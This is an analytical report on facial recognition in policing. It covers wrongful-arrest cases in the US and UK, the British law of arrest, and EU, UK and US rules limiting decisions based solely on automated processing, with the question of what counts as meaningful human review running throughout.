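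A wrongful arrest may still have little effect on a prosecution. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), Alabama officers arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's database listed a warrant for him. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier but had not updated the record. The officers found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unconstitutional but ruled, five to four, that prosecutors could use the evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence. The Court indicated that it might rule differently if police were reckless or the errors were systemic. A defendant could try to use that exception if a police force kept acting on a tool it knew produced false matches.

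### American rulings on face matches

The Kentucky case of Alain Vizcay Osorio has produced the clearest statement so far that a match alone is not probable cause. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed his suit to continue and refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity from it. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors had dropped the charges. According to ID Tech, he alleges that the detective's own department treats a match only as a lead.

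Some police, when defending themselves in court, have agreed that a facial recognition match alone does not justify an arrest. In Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon at his home, some 300 miles from the scene of the alleged crime, after what Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* calls a "93 percent match". *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, also in Biometric Update, reports that the sheriff's office that provided the comparison has since told the court that a match alone cannot supply probable cause. In Nevada, the officer who arrested a man named Killinger testified that an arrest based on a match needed corroboration and that he had none, according to a complaint quoted in *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, also in Biometric Update.

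*Woodruff* shows how weak corroboration can be. After a carjacking in Detroit in January 2023, a search using an image of a woman in a hat produced 73 candidates. An investigator chose Porcha Woodruff from them, and two colleagues approved the choice. Another detective put an eight-year-old photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked it out. Detective LaShauntia Oliver then applied for an arrest warrant, which a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved in turn.

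When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that police had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. But Oliver testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant. She told her superiors and the magistrate about the mistake and tried to reach the prosecutor's office. Woodruff was released that evening, and the court dismissed the charges almost three weeks later.

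Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for Oliver in August 2025. Levy found that Woodruff had not shown that the warrant application lacked probable cause as written, or that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. Levy also found that Oliver had no duty to investigate further when she knew of nothing that cleared Woodruff. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

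The ACLU argued on Woodruff's behalf that the face match had undermined the warrant, but the judge did not decide the question because Woodruff's own side declined to make that argument. The ACLU said that a line-up is poor corroboration for a face search because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so the witness is likely to choose the person it found. The judge found the ACLU's arguments compelling. Detroit police have since banned warrant requests that rest only on a match and a line-up. The same problem arises when an officer checks a match by comparing it with other photographs of the person. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch lax police work* describes the arrest of Angela Lipps, before which the officer apparently made such a comparison.

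A judge who approves a warrant can check a match only if police disclose it. In the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Tolbert* (2025), Cleveland detectives had video of a murder but no name for the killer. Days later they saw a man of similar build, clothing and gait, and sent pictures of him to a regional intelligence centre. The centre searched for matches using Clearview AI, a face recognition service. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert. The application to search Tolbert's flat said that police had "received an identification" through the centre. It didn't mention face recognition, or the centre's warning that results were only leads and needed independent verification.

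Police found a pistol and clothing in the flat. The trial judge excluded this evidence, but the appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025 because he had not made the necessary findings. It told him to decide whether the warrant application contained deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and whether the rest of it was enough to justify searching the flat. In January 2026 he found that it contained such falsehoods and that the rest was not enough, so he excluded the evidence again. The state appealed three days later. The appeal could succeed, because detectives had followed the killer on video to the area around Tolbert's building before they ran any search for a match. But the dispute is mainly about what the detective told the judge when applying for the warrant, so it may end without a ruling on whether a properly disclosed match could support a warrant.

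### Lawful arrests on wrong information

Under the British cases, only the arresting officer must justify an arrest, and she has to justify only her own reliance on the information. In *Hough*, the passenger was handcuffed because of a mistake. The officer had acted lawfully, and whoever made the entry had not made the arrest. The passenger's claim failed, and nobody had to explain how the mistake happened.

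An officer who reads that a passenger may have a gun has no time to trace the source, and it would be unfair to hold her personally responsible for a colleague's error in the record. But the defendant in *Hough* was the chief constable, not the officer. A force usually has to pay for a wrongful arrest only if the officer who made it acted unlawfully, so a rule that protects her also protects the force that kept the faulty record.

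A wrong face match may not be traceable to one person in the way a typing error is. The error could come from a poor image, a low threshold for alerts or a gap in the database, and different people may have been responsible for each. The constable can truthfully say that she relied on a system her force gave her and told her to trust. If a court accepts that her reliance was reasonable, then under *Hough* the arrested man cannot make the force justify the match in a claim for wrongful arrest.

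## Laws against decisions by machine alone

Some police decisions fall outside the law of arrest. Police can put a man on a list for repeated home visits, question a passenger at an airport or drop a burglary case, and none of this requires a constable to suspect anyone on reasonable grounds. In Europe, data protection law and AI law limit how far a computer may make decisions like these, but most of the limits apply only if the computer decides alone.

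### The European rule for police data

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is the European Union's data protection law for police and other criminal justice authorities. Its Article 11, *Automated individual decision-making*, requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The prohibition covers decisions based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour.

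Suppose software scores everyone with a criminal record in a city and puts the 50 highest scorers on a list for weekly police visits, and nobody looks at the names. The visits probably affect those people significantly, so the force can do this only if a law authorises it. That law must include safeguards, at least a right to have a person at the force intervene. Further conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity or face data that identifies people.

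The force can comply more easily by having an officer approve the list. The decision is then arguably no longer based solely on automated processing, so the force needs no special law. Article 11 doesn't specify how much the officer must do.

### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that escape harder in the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

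The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and its warning that companies could otherwise circumvent the rule. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of the lenders' behaviour.

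The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't govern police work against crime. But Article 11 uses very similar words, so the ruling would be a strong but not conclusive argument in a police case. The ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts.

Anyone making that argument would need evidence of how officers use the output. The case would resemble SCHUFA if a score above some threshold led to a home visit 98 times in 100, but not if investigators routinely rejected whole lists of possible matches from face recognition. The force might reply that its officers follow the score because it is usually right, but that may not help, since the CJEU's test concerns how heavily people rely on a score, whether or not their reliance is justified.

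The gap that worried the German court arose because one company calculated the score and another acted on it. A police force that runs its own software should be able to explain both steps, so the reasoning fits better when a national unit or another agency sends local officers a score they can't inspect.

### What a reviewer of passenger data must check

The CJEU had already considered human review in a case about air passengers. Under an EU directive, national units screen passenger name records, the details that airlines collect with a booking, for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive requires individual review of every positive match "by non-automated means". The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. The CJEU's press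 release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), reports that the court limited the powers under the directive to what is strictly necessary.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, summarise what the judges said the review is for. Reviewers must look for false positives and make sure that the results don't discriminate. They must use objective criteria to judge whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Member states must lay down clear and precise rules for these reviews, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling.

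A reviewer can do this only if she knows why the system picked the passenger. If it flagged him for an unusual route and a cash payment, she can find out whether he has family along the route. If she sees only the word "match", she can confirm little more than that the computer produced one. The court therefore ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria, or the weights they give them, without human intervention or review. It added that AI can be so opaque that no one can understand why a program produced a match, which would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. A system whose criteria stay fixed after training might avoid the objection to self-learning but could still be too opaque.

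This ruling binds the units that screen passengers but doesn't cover a detective looking at a face match. The Commission thinks the ruling may help interpret the phrase "human assessment" in the EU's newer AI law. The ruling is more specific about what a reviewer has to check than any statute in this section.

### Two prohibitions in the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how dangerous they are and prohibits some uses altogether. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The Act's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

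The Commission's guidelines apply this to police. A system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status is presumably illegal. A system is probably also illegal if it rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score, and leads police to register and monitor those children.

The prohibition doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Because of the word "already", an officer who had no interest in a man until the software scored him can't rely on this exception just by agreeing with the score. She needs facts about a crime, and the guidelines suggest that she will typically have reasonable suspicion before she uses the tool.

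The word "solely" creates a second loophole, because a police force can add other information to the assessment so that it no longer rests on profiling alone. To prevent abuse, the guidelines require the additions to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and they leave the rest to case-by-case judgement. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, lists predictions about places, administrative offences and companies as outside the prohibition altogether. The AI Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, and the think tank complains that the guidelines don't explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

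Article 5 also restricts live facial recognition. The same series stresses that the restrictions apply only when identification is remote, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Police may still use live facial recognition for certain serious purposes, with authorisation. Even then, Article 5(3) bars them from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. Recital 35, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the rule.

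This wording differs from Article 11 of the directive, which concerns automated processing and so may not apply once an officer is involved. Article 5(3) concerns the basis for the decision. If an officer detains a woman only because of an alert, the officer has made the decision but has arguably still based it solely on the output. On that reading, the officer's approval is not enough without corroboration. A force could answer that the officer also compared the two faces by eye, but it is unclear from the text whether that counts as a second basis or just another look at the first.

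Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. Around February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action under it.

### Oversight duties that start in December 2027

The AI Act classes many other police tools as high-risk and attaches detailed duties to them. Article 14, which the European Commission publishes in its current form, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

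- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26, also in the European Commission's edition, gives police forces and other users a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer assigned this role would need both to understand the tool and to have the authority to overrule it.

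Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If one investigator picks a face from a list and a colleague merely initials the form, that probably does not count as separate verification.

But the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so the exception could greatly weaken the rule. Without such a law, police must follow the two-person rule.

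Under Article 26(10), police who use retrospective facial recognition to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They can request it up to 48 hours after using the system. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence, which seems to include the common case of an unidentified robber on camera. In both situations, they must limit each search to what a specific investigation strictly needs and record it in the police file, and they may not take an adverse legal decision based solely on the result.

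None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| EU rule | When it applies to police |
|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Since 2018, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d), on predicting crime from profiling alone | Since 2 February 2025 |
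| AI Act, Article 5(3), on decisions based solely on live identification | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, on oversight and retrospective identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same two articles, for systems already on the market by then | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

As of December 2026, the AI Act forbids adverse decisions based solely on a live face match, but not yet those based solely on a retrospective match. People in the EU have to rely on Article 11 and national law for protection against the second kind.

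The postponement in the last row of the table applies to a model as a whole, including copies sold later. If a manufacturer lawfully sold one copy of a face search system before December 2027, a force could buy another copy of the same model in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee a particular level of understanding.

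### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain has become more permissive. Its police used to be allowed to make a significant decision by machine alone only if a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with new sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the parallel change for other organisations as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

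Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly serious adverse effect. The section doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This suggests that a reviewer needs to do more when the decision rests mainly on a score.

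The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, which includes biometric data that identifies people. A force may not let a machine take a significant decision on its own based even partly on such data unless the person has given explicit consent or the law requires or authorises the decision. Face matches therefore get more protection than scores built from addresses and past arrests. The Act doesn't specify how explicit the authorising law has to be.

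For other data, police can let the machine decide if they give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the earlier example, a British force could put the 50 highest scorers on its visiting list automatically, but it would have to tell them and hear their objections. It could not have them arrested automatically, because the law of arrest still requires a constable's own suspicion.

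Police can set aside all four safeguards when that is necessary for purposes such as national security, public security and avoiding harm to the prevention or investigation of crime. A force that does so must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, according to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*.

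This arrangement makes sense in some cases. If software adds a suspected drug courier to a surveillance list, telling him would ruin the investigation. But he then can't correct a mistake, such as being confused with a cousin of the same name, and must rely on the reviewer to catch it. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the review, so the police may act before it happens.

Ministers can also make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time and information, or to allow a quick click of approval to count. The data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and the government is planning separate legislation on police use of biometrics.

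### American rules on face matches

The United States has no general federal statute against solely automated police decisions. Federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, train their users, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

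"Principal basis" covers more systems than "solely". A face-matching app can be high-impact even if an officer makes every final decision, so an agency can't avoid the duties by adding a person. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, national security systems are exempt, and the memorandum doesn't bind city police or county sheriffs. It also isn't a statute, so a person wrongly detained by federal agents would have difficulty suing over a breach.

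Several states have gone further on facial recognition. Washington State bars agencies from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects and, unlike Britain, defines the term. The reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Alabama also prohibits police from relying on a match alone for probable cause, and Maryland requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. These laws regulate the evidence as well as the decision-maker, so an officer can't satisfy them just by agreeing with the software.

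These laws still don't specify how much evidence is enough. A police force could present a line-up built around the facial recognition match, like the one in Porcha Woodruff's case, as additional evidence. A defence lawyer would have a better argument against this in Maryland, where the law uses the word "independently", than in Washington, where it uses "sole".

Virginia law, by contrast, bars police from using a facial recognition match at all to establish probable cause in a warrant application, though a defendant can use one to show innocence. This is a real protection, because the detective has to build her case from other evidence. But the judge may never learn that police first found the suspect through software, and so may not think to ask whether the match influenced later witnesses.

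A few states have also legislated on police reports written with AI. Elsewhere, binding rules are rare. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision when a system's potential impact is high, but it covers federal administrative decisions, not arrests by city or provincial police. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require many organisations, including the federal police, to disclose in their privacy policies which significant decisions they make with substantial help from computer programs. This may tell people that such a system exists, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

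### What counts as meaningful

Most of the European and British rules stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. The most important question in this area of law is therefore what counts as "meaningful" involvement, which legislators have mostly left to regulators and courts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) finds it difficult to set clear standards for when oversight under Article 14 is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, and it expects testing for compliance to be complex too.

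Suppose a sergeant reviews 300 alerts in a shift. She has completed the training and may reject any alert without punishment. Washington's definition seems to cover her, and on paper she has the competence and authority that the AI Act will require. However, she has only about 90 seconds for each alert and no access to the records behind it. Her review is probably not meaningful in practice, but showing that would take evidence about what she does in that time and how many mistakes she finds.

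The people affected are badly placed to get this evidence. In Britain, a force has to tell someone about a significant decision, and let them contest it, only if the decision was solely automated. If the force believes the sergeant's involvement is meaningful, it will conclude that it doesn't owe them these safeguards. A court might disagree, but somebody would first have to bring a case, and the person with the best reason to do so may not know a machine was involved.

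## Searching for a suspect's face after a crime

Retrospective facial recognition usually begins with a picture of an unidentified person. Police in the United Kingdom ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), in which CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, describes an official inspection. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 in 2024. Several people handle each search, and most of them have some chance to catch a mistake.

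### From an image to an arrest

An investigator first chooses the probe image, the picture the software will compare with a database. She may have watched an hour of footage, but the software receives only the frame she picks. It will still look for the most similar faces if the face in that frame is blurred or half hidden by a cap. Poor pictures in the database are also a problem. Scotland's police inspectorate, HMICS, used the term "facial search" in its *Audit and assurance review of the use of the facial search functionality* because it considered the resolution of police photographs too low for facial recognition.

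An operator then runs the search. Other people have already decided which photographs the database holds and how alike two faces must be for the software to report a possible match. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. If police have never photographed the offender, every candidate the software returns is wrong.

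The operator sees the candidates ranked by similarity and compares their faces with the probe image. She can reject them all or forward one ranked far down the list. A UK government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes two human checks: a trained operator compares the faces, and the investigating officer reviews the result.

Information about a face search can get lost when the result is passed to an investigator. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the ACLU, Yu and Wessler describe how a bank's fraud investigator sent a picture of a suspect in Maryland to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her, but not who had run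 the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, so they could easily have mistaken an uncertain software match for an identification by someone who knew her.

The investigator decides what further enquiries to make, if any. In Williams's case the detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. They also ignored a name on a fraudulent cheque.

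The people who make an arrest may know the least about how the suspect was identified. In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma ran a routine identity check on Williams, found the Maryland warrants and detained her. The warrants were valid and in her name, so the staff had no reason to ask about a face search. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges.

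### Why a wrong candidate looks right

A face search looks for people who resemble the suspect, so the innocent people it returns will resemble the suspect too. If the software confused a suspect with only one stranger in a million, a search of 19 million photographs would still return about 19 strangers. A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but also more likely to include an innocent person who looks almost exactly like him.

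Because the software picks people who resemble the offender, a detective's agreement with it is much weaker evidence than it appears. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often she would agree if the man were guilty than if he were innocent. Suppose she would recognise 95 out of 100 real offenders, and might mistake a randomly chosen innocent man for the offender once in 1,000 times. Her agreement would then multiply the odds of his guilt by 950. But if the software chose an innocent man for his resemblance to the offender, she might make that mistake half the time, and her agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.9.

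Those figures are invented, but the effect is real, and it gets worse as the software improves. A better algorithm's wrong suggestions look more like the suspect, so people find them harder to reject. Experiments show that even trained staff often misjudge unfamiliar faces.

A witness at a line-up has the same difficulty, as the ACLU argued in Porcha Woodruff's case, and the choice of the other photographs can make it worse. Police usually add about five "fillers", people they know to be innocent. If the software picked the suspect from millions of faces and an officer picked the fillers from a much smaller set, the suspect will probably look most like the offender whether or not he is guilty. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Taking the fillers from the software's candidate list would make the test fairer, though a witness who felt obliged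 to choose someone could still pick the suspect by chance.

Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face. Height, tattoos, fingerprints and phone records can contradict a match because the software did not use them to choose the candidate.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. According to charging documents described in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo police used facial recognition to identify the woman in the surveillance video as Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee.

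That July, US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that she had never been to North Dakota or on an aeroplane. She stayed in a Tennessee jail until the end of October, when officers took her to Fargo. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* cites bank records that put her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

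Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, their chief, Dave Zibolski, gave a different account, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Fargo had no facial recognition software of its own, but police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, did. West Fargo's officers searched with the photographs on the fake identity cards, got Lipps's name and passed it to Fargo. Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures.

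So the search had linked Lipps to a picture on a card, and nobody had run a face search on the woman at the bank counter. As Zibolski pointed out, a person who uses a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. The software may have matched Lipps to the picture correctly, in which case a perfect algorithm would not have prevented the arrest.

West Fargo police could have made clear which image they had used. They told MPR News that they shared the lead at Fargo's request, and that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

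The Fargo detectives had the best chance to prevent the arrest. They needed to ask West Fargo about the image and find out where Lipps had been that spring. They apparently compared other photographs of her, but that could not settle either point. A prosecutor or judge could have asked the same questions before approving the warrant, but would have had to suspect that the detectives' account of the search was wrong.

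After that, Lipps had few ways to get anyone to look at the evidence. The marshals had a valid warrant. In an extradition between American states, the court mostly checks the paperwork and whether the prisoner is the person named in it, which Lipps was. Nobody with the power to drop the case had to consider her alibi until she reached North Dakota.

Zibolski banned his officers from using other departments' face searches and promised training. He apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. MPR News includes no statement from the software's maker. Lipps sued for $10 million in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the police deny wrongdoing.

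### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

The best-known American case began with the theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Police had a dim security image of a man in a cap. A search of driving licence photographs returned an old picture of Robert Williams as the ninth match, and an analyst chose it as a lead. Detectives then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, and the contractor picked Williams.

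Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. He spent 30 hours in detention, though he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, according to TechYes, a technology site. The prosecutor's office apologised, and the police department admitted to "sloppy investigative work". The ACLU, which sued on his behalf, called the probe image "woefully substandard".

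The computer had ranked eight other photographs above the suspect's, so a person chose him. A second person confirmed the choice by comparing his photograph with the same footage. Detectives counted this as a witness identification, and the case formally had two human checks and a line-up.

Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years:

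- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not put a person in a line-up because of a face search unless independent and reliable evidence also links that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

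The second rule is the most important because it requires detectives to look for other evidence before a witness sees the lookalike. Once a witness has sincerely picked the wrong man, the mistake is very hard to undo. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law.

### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested because of a face search, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In an earlier article, Wessler counted seven, nearly all of them Black. Most of the known victims are still Black, but recent cases include several white people, such as Lipps and Kimberlee Williams.

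Yu and Wessler name 14 of these people and describe what went wrong. Police often overlooked visible differences. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had full sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Four people lived far from the crime scene, and police appear not to have checked whether they had been nearby.

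This information was easy to get, and in several cases police already had it. The detectives needed only to do the ordinary work they would have done on an anonymous tip, which did not require understanding the algorithm. They might well have scrutinized a tip more, since officers know that a caller can be malicious or mistaken.

The count cannot show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody has a national figure for searches or for the arrests that follow. It is also almost certainly too low. Yu and Wessler's list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024. Other cases may go uncounted because an innocent person pleads guilty to get out of jail or never learns that police used facial recognition.

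### Error rates in the British police database

Britain has better evidence about the software. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm in the Police National Database for the Home Office. One measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate. When the similarity threshold was low, this rate varied widely between groups.

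| Person in the probe image | False positive identification rate | Searches with a wrong candidate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | fewer than 1 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

A higher threshold greatly reduces these differences, but it also removes correct candidates. Police chiefs raised the threshold in September 2024, after learning of the bias, and reversed the decision a month later. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

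The forces had a serious argument against a stricter threshold, because some of the candidates it left out must have been guilty. The Home Office's guide, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes a man who tried to attack a woman after she got off a bus. Police matched him to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier, a match that a stricter threshold could have missed. They arrested him within 48 hours, and he is now serving a life sentence.

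But the lower threshold puts more wrong candidates in front of the operator, and a disproportionate number of them are Black or Asian. The government relied on people to deal with these errors. Its summary of the tests, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, says the police are confident their "established training, processes and operational practices" protect the public from the bias.

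Human review could greatly reduce the number of errors without distributing them more fairly. Suppose operators reject nine out of ten wrong candidates, whatever the candidate's ethnicity. Errors per 1,000 searches fall from 99 to about 10 for Black women and from 0.4 to 0.04 for white people. Black women are still about 250 times as likely as white people to be wrongly put forward. To remove the gap, operators would have to be far better at rejecting wrong candidates who are Black women than those who are white. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results don't show whether operators are.

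Officials were also looking for a new algorithm, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. That should help, but even the top performer in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. These are the two extremes, so the gap between most groups is much smaller.

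The human checks did not protect Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. Thames Valley Police used a face search to investigate a burglary in a city he had never visited, 100 miles from his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers handcuffed him at home and held him for almost ten hours. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger. Both men were of South Asian heritage. This case alone cannot show that the bias in the algorithm caused the mistake, but an officer who compared the faces should have noticed an age gap like that.

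### What the inspectors found

The government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to check whether the safeguards worked. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

Its report, published in November 2026, contradicts much of the government's confidence. Some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match "without carrying out sufficient checks". iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek news report on the inspection, adds that the people who decide whether a match justifies knocking on someone's door do not always seem to have clear instructions.

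According to CaraComp's summary, forces also did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. As a result, someone whose picture should have been deleted years ago can still come up as a candidate in a search and become a suspect.

The inspectors also found that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match. Forces got 14% under the stricter threshold in 2024, which suggests that they are now using a more permissive threshold, although the two figures may not cover the same searches. "Some cases" could mean a handful or several thousand, and the 74% does not measure how many of the candidates were the right person. But the findings show that the practices the government relied on to offset the bias were not reliably in place. Earlier that month, the government had promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the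 Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### A lead, not evidence

Police in North America and Europe say that a face match is a lead, not evidence. An investigator may use it to decide whom to look into, but needs further evidence before arresting anyone. The rule works only if that evidence could have shown the match to be wrong. A man's work rota could do so by showing that he was on shift during the robbery, but a second look at his face is a poor check because the investigator will probably see the same resemblance that brought him to her attention.

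Officers can break this rule while believing they are following it. The detectives who compared photographs of Kimberlee Williams did more than read the search result, as did those who showed a line-up in Robert Williams's case. Other officers never learn that the lead came from software, or don't tell the judge. Yu and Wessler say that the Maryland police concealed the face search when they applied for a warrant.

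Fargo's ban on other departments' searches would have prevented the Lipps arrest as it happened, but it restricts where a match comes from, not what detectives do with it. An officer could still get a wrong name from the state database, decide that the woman's driving licence photograph looks similar, and apply for a warrant. Detroit's rules address this problem better because they require independent evidence. However, in some crimes an image of the suspect's face is the only evidence police have, so even a correct match may not lead to an arrest.

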